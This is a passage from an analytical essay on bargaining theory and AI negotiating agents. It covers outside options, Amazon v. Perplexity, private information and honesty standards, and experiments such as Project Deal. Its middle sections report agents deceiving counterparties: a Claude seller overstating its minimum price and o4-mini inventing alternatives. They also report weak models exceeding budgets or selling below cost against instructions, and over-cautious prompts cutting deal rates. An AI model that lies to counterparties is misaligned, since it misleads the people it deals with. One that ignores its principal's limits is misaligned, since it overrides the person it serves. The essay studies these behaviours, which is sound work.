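Outside options set the range of possible prices, as the shop's 100 and the dealer's 60 did at the start. A better offer from the shop or the dealer narrows that range, but the two theories give different predictions of how far the price moves. Suppose the bicycle is worth 100 to the buyer, both discount factors are 0.9, and a shop sells the same model for 90. Under Nash's rule, the price falls from 80 to 75, halfway between 60 and 90, because the buyer could now gain 10 by buying from the shop. In Rubinstein's game, the price stays at about 79. The buyer has no reason to turn down 79 and pay 90 at the shop, so the seller can ignore the shop's offer.

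If the shop charges 70, the price falls in both theories. In Rubinstein's, the seller can't ask for more than 70 on his turn. That would gain him 10, which is worth 9 to him a round earlier, so the buyer opens at 69. Nash's rule gives 65. Economists call Rubinstein's result the outside option principle, meaning that an alternative helps only if it is good enough to use. Nash's rule fits better when talks might collapse by accident and leave the buyer to buy from the shop. An agent that cannot tell which situation it is in should look for a quote of 70 before putting much effort into telling the seller about one of 90.

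The agent must also be able to reach the alternative. Suppose one shop charges 70 but blocks AI agents, while another admits them and charges 90. The buyer's agent might then pay the seller 85 and report a saving of 5, even though the buyer has paid 15 more than she needed to. The blocking shop loses a sale, and the seller gains from the block despite having no part in it.

Retailers differ in how much access they give AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, a fashion group, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Shoppers can choose Walmart goods in Google's assistant Gemini, but Walmart's own agent then takes over the basket. Amazon blocks outside agents while building its own.

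PYMNTS describes Walmart's aim as letting AI in without losing its direct relationship with the customer. The same concern probably explains much of the resistance from other retailers. A shop that lets another company's agent handle the whole purchase risks becoming one entry in a price comparison, with fewer chances to show the customer anything else.

Amazon is well placed to refuse to deal with AI agents because it has a better outside option than the companies that make them. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website. If those shoppers would come anyway, Amazon loses little by blocking agents, while an agent that can't buy from Amazon is much less useful to its owner.

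### Amazon v. Perplexity

One of those companies, the AI search company Perplexity, has so far won on appeal. It makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued and obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August 2026. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In their view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

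The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", as reported in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

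Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic, but a decision about a temporary ban is weak support for such a broad claim. The lawsuit was still under way after the August ruling, as Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted. Lifting the ban also doesn't oblige Amazon to make its site work for agents. In November, Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) still listed Amazon among the sites that had blocked them. For now, a shopper's agent may be legally allowed to shop on Amazon but still be unable to use it as an alternative.

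### Do language models bargain as the theory predicts?

They respond to patience in the direction theory predicts, but too weakly. The table compares the buyer's average share of the surplus in Liang and Xu's experiment with the theoretical benchmark, which allows for the buyer's private information about demand. The last column converts the shares to bicycle prices.

| Discount factors | Share in theory | Actual share | Bicycle price, theory and actual |
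|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | about 13% | 40.2% | 95 and 84 |
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | about 91% | 70.9% | 64 and 72 |

All nine models moved the extreme splits closer to even. Proposing first hardly mattered. Buyers got 54.1% when they proposed first and 52.8% when they didn't, whereas Rubinstein's formula gives an average difference of about 8 points across the patience settings used. The agents also took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory.

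Patience explained most of the variation that the experiment's design produced, but only about 14% of all the variation in how agents split the surplus. More patience wasn't always better. When each round of delay reduced a deal's value to the principal by 10%, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, with a prompt that stated the true discount factor of 0.9. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt described them as less patient than their principal.

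A competition among AI agents and people produced a similar pattern. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) entered an agent that followed fixed rules and estimated the smallest share of the pot that opposing agents would accept from it. When their agent's discount factor was 0.95, opponents with a discount factor of 0.8 typically required about 30%, and opponents who lost nothing by waiting required a little over half. In Rubinstein's game, which has no final round, those opponents would get 17% and the entire pot, respectively. In replays of past games, a version of the agent that played only the theoretical strategy scored at least 5 percentile points below one that adapted to how others actually played. A version that insisted on even splits did about as badly.

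If sellers' agents behave like this, a tireless agent is worth less than the earlier table suggests, and prices of 61.5 and 98.1 are too extreme. Even so, real buyers who were more patient paid less in the study of 25 million eBay negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues cite.

There is much less evidence on outside options. Liang and Xu fixed them at zero, as did *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 13 language-model agents. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It gave a seller's agent three buyers with hidden budgets and seven messages to divide among them. GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, contacted an average of 2.94 buyers, but only 38% of its deals were with the highest-budget buyer, little better than the 33% expected from choosing at random. A smaller model that the researchers had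 trained on the profit from its deals picked that buyer 99.5% of the time. With five buyers who varied more, the gap narrowed to 47% for GPT-5.1 and 71% for the smaller model.

GPT-5.1 had alternatives but mostly failed to use them. Agents also sometimes claim alternatives they don't have. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. Neither result shows whether a model bargains harder when its real alternative improves. An experiment could test that by cutting the shop's price from 100 to 90 and then to 70 while keeping everything else the same. If the negotiated price of the bicycle changed only when the shop's price reached 70, the agents would be treating alternatives as Rubinstein's bargainers do.

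## Private information, bluffing and honesty

Nash's rule and Rubinstein's formula both assume that the buyer and the seller know each other's limits. In a real sale, the buyer knows she would pay 100 and the seller knows he would accept 60, but neither knows the other's figure. *Private information* is anything relevant to a deal that only one side knows. It gives both sides a reason to seem less keen than they are, and they can miss a deal that would have suited both.

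### Why good deals fail

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, 1983) analyzes a simple case in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price in secret. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale. For example, each side might think the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 120.

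A buyer with a limit of 80 should bid less than 80. Each 1 she takes off her bid lowers the price by 0.5 if the sale still goes through. The first sales she loses this way would have been at prices close to 80, so they were worth almost nothing to her. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than his limit. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the buyer bids 20 plus two-thirds of her limit, and the seller asks for 33.3 plus two-thirds of his. (The formulas apply to buyers above 60 and sellers below 100, since the others have no chance of a sale.)

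With limits of 100 and 60, the buyer bids about 87, the seller asks for about 73, and they trade at 80. With limits of 80 and 65, she bids 73.3 and he asks for 76.7, so there is no sale, although any price from 65 to 80 would have suited both. They trade only if the gap between their limits is at least 20, a quarter of the range. Chatterjee and Samuelson let both limits run from 0 to 1, which makes the required gap 1/4. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% of all pairs trade. The lost sales are the least valuable, so traders still realise about 84% of the possible gains.

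Better rules can't remove the loss. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no way of bargaining can meet these four conditions at once:

1. The sale happens whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's.
2. Each side does best by acting on its true limit if the other does so too.
3. Neither side, knowing its own limit, expects to lose by taking part.
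4. Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

The theorem assumes that the two limits are independent, that each can take any value within some range, and that the ranges overlap. It also assumes that both sides care only about their average gain in money.

It holds because of the payments needed to make both sides report their limits honestly. If the buyer's payment rose with the limit she reported, she would report a lower one. So she has to pay the lowest limit she could have reported and still got the bicycle, which is the seller's 60. For the same reason, the seller has to receive the highest limit he could have reported and still sold it, which is the buyer's 100. Somebody else would then have to contribute the difference of 40. Other schemes arrange the payments differently, but in this example none needs a smaller contribution on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that 84%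 is the most that any rules can achieve here without outside money.

The theorem doesn't apply if both sides can be sure a deal exists. If every buyer would pay at least 80 and every seller would accept 80, they can trade at 80. The tests in *Used Car Salesbots?* are of this kind. For example, the seller's limit for a bag of rice is always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 always works. The agents closed at least 97.5% of deals in every condition, but that is weak evidence of how they would perform when a deal might not exist.

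Bergemann and colleagues hid both sides' price limits in their tournament and found that the effective strategies used a sequence of offers to charge different buyers different prices. A seller who asks for 110, then 95, then 80 may sell early to a keen buyer and still sell to a reluctant one later. Weaker models did well only when the gap between the limits was wide. This fits the theory, in which deals fail when there is little to gain from them.

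### When words carry information

The buyer could tell the seller her limit. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can convey information only to the extent that the two sides' interests overlap. A buyer with a limit of 100 and one with a limit of 70 would both like the seller to believe 70, so he learns nothing from "my limit is 70". But he can believe "I can only collect it on Saturday", because both sides want to avoid a wasted trip.

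Even talk about price can be informative. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining*, describe negotiations in which a buyer who admits to being keen gets a worse price but makes the seller more willing to keep talking. Only a buyer with a lot to gain might accept that trade-off.

Language models respond less predictably to the wording of a negotiation. When Liang and Xu allowed agents to exchange only numbers, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but the results shifted in the seller's favour for Google's two stronger models.

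### Disclosing, withholding, bluffing and lying

An agent can do at least four things with what it knows, though people often treat honesty in bargaining as a choice between telling the other side everything and deceiving it. In the table, the buyer's limit and the shop's price are both 100.

| Act | What the buyer's agent writes | May a US lawyer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing | "My client can pay up to 100." | With the client's consent |
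| Withholding | "I don't discuss my client's limit." | Generally yes |
| Bluffing about the limit | "My client won't go above 70." | Generally yes |
| Lying about facts | "The shop sells the same model for 75." | No |

A low offer is none of these. An agent that offers 65 hasn't said that its client would refuse 66.

The last column follows Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment on the rule adds that lawyers generally have no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts. It also says that people ordinarily don't take estimates of price or value, or claims about what settlement a party would accept, as statements of material fact. In a 2006 opinion, the association gave the example of an employer's lawyer violating the rule by telling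 a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing that it would cost $20.

One reason to allow bluffs about a buyer's limit, but not false claims about a shop's prices or another buyer's offer, is that a seller who expects bluffs can ignore them but would have to check every claim of the other kind. But this convention protects only people who know about it. Someone selling a bicycle for the first time may take "won't go above 70" literally.

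Anthropic's constitution for Claude is stricter. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent its interests. It rules out white lies and true statements chosen to mislead, but lets Claude keep things confidential. Honesty generally takes priority over helping operators and users, so Claude should refuse if a buyer tells it to invent a rival offer.

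Bluffing about a limit is a harder case. On the plainer reading of the constitution, Claude should not say "my client won't go above 70" when the client would, because the bluff works only if the seller believes something false. A lawyer might argue that the constitution's honesty rules don't cover this, since they apply to sincere assertions and experienced negotiators don't take such a statement at face value.

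OpenAI's Model Spec is less specific on this point. The honesty default in the October 2025 version is that the assistant should not mislead the user, which doesn't settle what an agent may tell a seller. OpenAI revised the document in August and October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August changes concern teenagers, unsupported premises and clarity about the model's own limits. For October, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists changes on core values, human intent, oversight, memory, personalization and side effects. Neither summary mentions counterparties.

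### Is an honest agent at a disadvantage?

An honest agent can still open low, refuse to name its limit and walk away, but it can't falsely claim that its limit is 70. Honesty costs the buyer 20 if the seller would have believed that claim and come down from 90 to 70, and nothing if he ignores all such claims. The disadvantage is therefore largest against trusting counterparties, and current models seem fairly trusting. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, agents that didn't know the other side's limit scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity when facing an agent that knew both limits. A score of 2 means evaluating claims critically, and 3 means tending to trust them.

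On the other hand, an honest agent can make claims that no one would believe from a bluffer. In the earlier example, the seller names a final price of 90 because he thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 120, so a buyer with a limit of 80 goes without the bicycle. If he knows that her agent never lies, and the agent tells him that her limit is below 90, he believes it is between 60 and 90, and his best price is 75. She then buys the bicycle and gains 5, and he gains 15 instead of nothing.

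Buyers with limits above 90 can't make that statement through an honest agent. If they say nothing, the seller concludes that their limits are between 90 and 120, and his best price is still 90. So the statement helps some buyers and the seller without hurting anyone. If agents could lie, every buyer would claim to be below 90, and the seller would learn nothing from the claim and go back to asking for 90. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) analyses more general cases in which customers can prove that their value lies within some range.

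Notice that the agent gains by being vague, since revealing the exact limit would have let the seller ask for 80.

This advantage depends on the seller knowing that the agent is honest, either from its reputation or from inspecting its code. Even then, he may assume that an agent which won't state an exact limit is hiding a high one. If so, he will ask for 120, and a buyer with a limit of 100 will have to reveal it to get a deal. An agent can avoid this by refusing to discuss any client's limit, but then it can't help the buyer whose limit is 80 by disclosing it.

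Principals can also lie to their own agents. If two honest agents exchanged their principals' true limits and split the difference, they would find every worthwhile deal. But a buyer who expects this has a reason to tell her agent that her limit is 87 instead of 100, and the agent would then honestly report a false number. Both principals would understate their keenness, as they did in the sealed-bid game, and the same deals would fail. So honest agents avoid the inefficiency in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem only if their principals are honest with them, or if the agents can work out the limits for themselves.

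### What agents hide and what they reveal

Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment shows how models handle private information when theory gives a precise prediction. A seller can make each unit of stock for 30, and a buyer purchases it to resell for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. They have at most ten rounds to negotiate a quantity and a total payment. A buyer who knows that demand will be high has a reason to pretend it will be low, so that the seller expects less profit to share.

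In the equilibrium, the seller quickly learns whether the buyer's demand is high or low. If the buyer proposes first, her order reveals her demand and the seller accepts. If the seller proposes first, he offers a contract that a high-demand buyer accepts immediately. A low-demand buyer rejects it and proposes another in the second round.

When buyers went first, the models behaved much as predicted, with opening orders averaging 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers did worse, because their opening offers averaged 60.5 units, close to the midpoint of the two demand levels, and so didn't separate high-demand buyers from low-demand ones. Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds of bargaining largely to these offers. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the available surplus before counting delay. They realised 66.2% after subtracting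 the cost of delay stated in the prompts, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

A classifier that read the models' reasoning found that models playing high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in an average of 13.8% of turns, while those playing low-demand buyers tried to signal their true type in 64.7%. But the imitation was least common when buyers were impatient, the opposite of the equilibrium prediction. The models' reasoning seems to reflect that hiding high demand can benefit a buyer, but not when it does.

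Less capable agents often reveal the principal's limit. Liu (2026) tested this in *Faithful Delegates?* with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. The benchmark checks whether AI agents meet duties that human agents owe under US agency law, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within their authority. If the agent states the principal's limit, a scripted counterparty offers exactly that amount and refuses to improve on it.

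Liu ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the negotiations. Depending on the model, they disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of cases, averaging about a third. All but one disclosed the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than it. In one case, an agent asked a broadband company for $165 in compensation and threatened a formal complaint unless it paid at least $145. The company's script settled at $145.

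Most of the leaks happened without any trickery by the counterparty. Limit disclosures were only 1 percentage point higher when the counterparty tried to extract private facts than when it was cooperative. The models breached at least one of the three duties named above in 48% of their deals. The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, reached the right outcome without a breach in 75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for a simple rule-based agent.

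Liu measured the effect of a leak by adding one sentence to the rule-based agent's messages that revealed its limit. The agent's average gain fell from 70% of the best achievable result to zero. The same change lowered two language models' gains by about 30 percentage points in negotiations where they would otherwise have kept the limit secret and where they reached a deal both with and without the added sentence. These are worst-case figures because the scripted opponent exploits every leak it detects, which current models often fail to do. Liu also did not test the leading commercial models, and turned off or limited reasoning in the models tested.

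Telling agents to be more careful can make them too cautious to be useful. Under one set of protective instructions, Qwen3.5-9B committed fewer breaches, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26%. A software check on binding actions stopped nearly all unauthorised deals but had no effect on leaks because it didn't inspect the messages.

*Used Car Salesbots?*, the best recent measurement of dishonesty in bargaining, found that more capable models have the opposite fault. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself over cheap groceries, and GPT-5.2 rated how honest the agents were about their own price limits, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. When one agent knew both limits and the other knew only its own, the better-informed agent averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. When neither knew the other's limit,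 sellers scored lower than buyers for every model. In one negotiation, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its true one.

Opus 4.7 had the lowest overall score, 1.11, despite Anthropic's strict written standard. Anthropic warns in its constitution that training may fall short of the document's ideals. A second model, GLM 5.2, rated all the negotiations and also ranked Opus 4.7 last, but it was more likely to call a statement an outright lie, so the scores are better for comparing models than for counting lies.

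The misleading talk brought no visible benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 as buyer got 32% of the surplus when only the buyer knew both limits, equivalent to paying 87 for the bicycle, and about 71% when only the seller knew both, equivalent to paying 72. The other four models showed the same pattern, which is the reverse of what theory predicts. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with offers beyond it in about two-thirds of negotiations and held out for a good price, while agents that knew it made less demanding offers and conceded more.

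Talking may even have hurt the informed side. When the researchers limited GPT-5.2 to making offers without messages, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half. But these results don't prove that lying is unprofitable, because when a model plays both sides, anything one copy gains by lying is a loss to the other. A fairer test would pit honest and dishonest versions of one agent against the same counterparties. The researchers did find that a small model became less honest when they trained it for profit as a buyer or as a seller (see "Which traits make an effective negotiating agent").

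The two tests suggest that few models are good at withholding information, which is what an honest agent most needs to do well. An agent can say "I don't discuss my client's limit" without revealing the limit or lying about it. Because the tests used different models and prompts, they don't show that models move from leaking to misleading as they improve.

### Can fixed rules replace haggling?

If agents reveal too much or mislead each other, one remedy is to replace negotiation with a fixed procedure that uses the preferences they submit. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this on markets without prices. Five agents, playing job seekers, students or parents, each wanted a place with one of five others, playing companies or schools. In some markets the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, while in others the applicants ranked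 the companies or schools and a procedure assigned the places.

One procedure was *deferred acceptance*, in which every applicant starts by applying to its first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A company can drop the applicant it is keeping if one it prefers applies, and the process ends when there are no more rejections. An applicant can't gain by submitting a false ranking. If everyone is truthful, the result is also *stable*, meaning that no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

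Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials of each setting with GPT-5.2 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deferred acceptance gave stable results at least 86% of the time in every setting. Free negotiation between randomly paired agents gave stable results at most 60% of the time. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, and in a few settings almost always reached a stable result.

The agents were also more truthful than people in two markets where a comparison was possible. They submitted their true rankings under deferred acceptance 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for human subjects in an earlier experiment. But the Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final immediately, so it can reward a false ranking. Many agents misreported under it, and those agents often got a better place. The models' honesty depended heavily on whether the rules rewarded it, and also on how easy the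 rules were to follow. Gemini was typically truthful only 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a more complicated procedure in which applicants can't gain by lying either.

Every agent in the experiment knew everyone's preferences, so the results don't show how well a procedure would work when limits are hidden. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a single buyer and seller have private limits whose ranges overlap, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. For example, a marketplace could announce a price of 80 and ask each side whether it accepts. Both sides would do best to answer honestly, but a buyer willing to pay up to 100 and a seller willing to accept 85 would miss a good deal. With limits spread evenly from 40 to 120, the fixed price realises 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for sealed bids.

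A market with many buyers and sellers can do better than one with a single buyer and seller. Suppose four buyers would pay 110, 100, 90 and 70 for similar bicycles, and four sellers would accept 50, 60, 75 and 95. Three sales are worthwhile. In a simplified version of R. Preston McAfee's *A Dominant Strategy Double Auction* (1992), the marketplace cancels the least valuable sale, between the buyer at 90 and the seller at 75, and uses their limits as prices for the other two. The remaining buyers pay 90 each and the remaining sellers receive 75 each. Nobody who trades can get a better price by lying, because someone else's limit sets it. The cancelled sale would have produced 15 of the 115 in possible gains, and the marketplace keeps 30 of the rest. Cancelling a sale matters less as the number of traders grows, but with only one buyer and one seller it would prevent any trade.

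## When one side has the better agent

A persuasive agent might gain a lot in ordinary haggling, but its persuasiveness gains nothing in an auction like McAfee's, where the rules set the price. People choosing an agent to haggle for them will want to know how large the gain is.

That means separating bargaining skill from bargaining position. The buyer's position consists of her limit, her patience, her alternatives and what she knows, and it is the same whichever agent she uses. Skill is how much of the surplus an agent wins from a given position. If a shop cuts its price for the same bicycle to 70, her position improves, and she never has to pay more than 70, even with a poor agent. If only her agent changes and the price falls from 80 to 75, the saving of 5 comes from skill.

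An agent's bargaining position limits how much its skill can earn. If the shop charges 100, the best agent could save up to 40 more than the worst, but if the shop charges 66, it could save at most 6 more. A highly skilled agent is therefore worth most when there are few alternatives, and adds little when ten shops sell the same thing.

A better position doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, better-informed agents did worse than their opponents. When Cosentino and colleagues told only the seller's agent what the buyer cared about, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the choice of model explained two to eight times as much of the variation in results as the type of counterparty did.

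### Project Deal

To measure an agent's skill, researchers need to keep the people and goods the same and change only the agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

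Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know that the models differed, or which run was real, until after they had answered a survey. The real run was one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody had to honor a deal that Haiku had made. In that run, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to exchange the goods.

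| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

The average price was $20.05, so each price effect was about an eighth of the price. If the effect grew in proportion to the price, a better agent would be worth about 10 on a bicycle selling for 80, or a quarter of the surplus, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does. Anthropic also warns that the estimates may overstate the price effects, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities. Finding better opportunities would still help their principals, but through skill at searching rather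 than haggling.

A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller both times. In a published conversation that ended at $65, the buyer's agent, which was playing a weary cowboy at its principal's request, said in its first message that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent still asked for only about $75, and they settled at $65 after an offer of $55. Even the stronger model, then, revealed its principal's budget when buying and failed to exploit that information when selling. The $27 gap was also unusually large. Among 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, with Opus selling in one and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

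Telling an agent to be aggressive made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for those asking prices shrank the effect to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who told their agents to be aggressive paid $0.56 more, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

In the car negotiations that Imas and colleagues ran, the wording of the instructions mattered much more than the choice of model, perhaps because participants wrote whole playbooks and could practise. Participants in Project Deal gave only a few remarks in an interview that lasted less than ten minutes, and an instruction like "negotiate hard" leaves the model to decide which offer to make next.

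The participants were volunteers from one company who traded small items with colleagues, and at least one of them asked for an agent that wouldn't seem like a haggler. The two models came from opposite ends of one developer's range. The results are good evidence that a better model can get better prices, but they don't reliably show how much better those prices would be between strangers or in a house sale.

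Liang and Xu found a similar gap between two OpenAI models in their supply-chain negotiations. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. Leading models from different developers also had unequal results. Gemini-3-Pro earned $587 when selling to Qwen3-Max, which earned $315 when selling to Gemini-3-Pro. Some of that gap may come from bargaining style rather than ability, since deals between copies of the same Qwen model also favor the buyer.

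### Weaker models and bad deals

Tests of older models show how much a very weak agent can cost its user. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the buyer's budget. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself.

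Zhu and colleagues' baseline was a set of negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both sides. Replacing the seller with one of three weaker models lowered the average price by 7% to 14%, while replacing the buyer raised it by only 1% to 2%. They describe the drop in price as sellers earning up to 14% less, but their figures compare sale prices, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. If a seller has paid 60 for a bicycle and the price falls 14% from 80 to about 69, his profit falls from 20 to 9.

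Throughout the study, the buyer's choice of model mattered less than the seller's. The average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Project Deal found nearly equal effects in the two roles, so this imbalance may be specific to the older models or to a setting where only the seller knew the cost.

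Weak agents also agreed to deals they were instructed to reject. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For OpenAI's o3, the figures were 2.7% and 0.5%. In some of the tests, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so no price could suit both. If a buyer who values the bicycle at 48 gets it from a seller who needs 60, they lose 12 between them, whatever the price.

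Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget early and the agent revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then made offers close to the budget. Other agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the talks ended at the 30-round limit.

Buyers with generous budgets generally got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest averages. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also saw agents accept the first price that fell within a large budget. Someone who tells an agent how much money is in her account, instead of how much a bicycle is worth to her, may therefore pay more than she needs to.

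### What a better negotiator can't fix

An agent can also get a good price for the wrong item. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, looked at how well agents know the people they trade for. Employees across six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

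Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent that had to choose between two books still often chose the one its principal liked less.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. Better haggling doesn't solve that problem, since an agent that misjudges its principal's tastes only becomes more likely to get a book the principal won't read. A longer interview with the principal might help, but it would also give the agent more information to leak.

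Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. For someone trading through an agent, the two projects together suggest using a good model and spending time telling it what she wants rather than telling it to be tough.

### Would everyone upgrading be a waste?

If a better agent gets a better price, each side has a reason to pay for one. Suppose ordinary agents on both sides would settle on 80 for the bicycle. An upgrade costs 4 and moves the price by 10 in favor of whoever has it. If both sides upgrade, the effects cancel and the price is still 80.

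| Who upgrades | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Buyer only | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Seller only | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Each side does better by upgrading its agent, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and end up worse off than if neither had. Project Deal's estimates fit this pattern. An Opus seller raised the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowered it by $2.45, so giving both sides Opus would raise the price by only about $0.23.

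If the sides can keep spending, the loss can grow. Suppose each side's share of the surplus equals its share of the total spending on agents, so that a buyer who spends 6 against the seller's 2 gets three-quarters. In equilibrium, each spends 10. They still split the surplus evenly, but together they spend half of it on agents.

This argument for an arms race depends on upgrades being expensive. If the better model costs only 0.10 more to run, two upgrades waste 0.20. Its developer might still charge 4 for each upgrade, leaving the buyer and seller 8 poorer in total, but most of that money would be a transfer to the developer rather than waste. Many people will also have already paid for a strong model to use for other work, so better bargaining costs them nothing extra.

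Skilled haggling can take longer, too. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, when the agent was the seller and made the first offer, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro closed in about two rounds and kept 55% of the surplus, equivalent to selling the bicycle for 82. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 took four to five rounds and kept at least 75%, equivalent to 90 or more. A few extra messages between programs matter very little unless somebody is waiting for the result.

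A more serious objection is that better agents can create surplus as well as move it from one side to the other. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, which would make some trades worthwhile that aren't now. In the bicycle example, suppose ordinary agents fail to close a quarter of such sales and upgraded agents close them all. Ordinary agents then produce an average surplus of 30, while upgraded agents produce 32 after the cost of the upgrades, so the buyer and seller together are better off with the upgrades. They would break even if ordinary agents failed to close a fifth of sales.

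It's hard to tell whether stronger models really find more deals. Opus users in Project Deal completed about two more deals than Haiku users, a large difference given that participants averaged just over five in the real run. But the Opus agents may have just reached the same buyers and sellers first. Anthropic counted 782 deals across the four runs, with 186 in the real run and an average of about 199 in the other three. Two of those three included Haiku agents. Unless the other all-Opus run had more than 224 deals, the mixed markets averaged at least as many deals as the real one. That doesn't settle the matter, because a market can produce many deals and still match people with the wrong goods.

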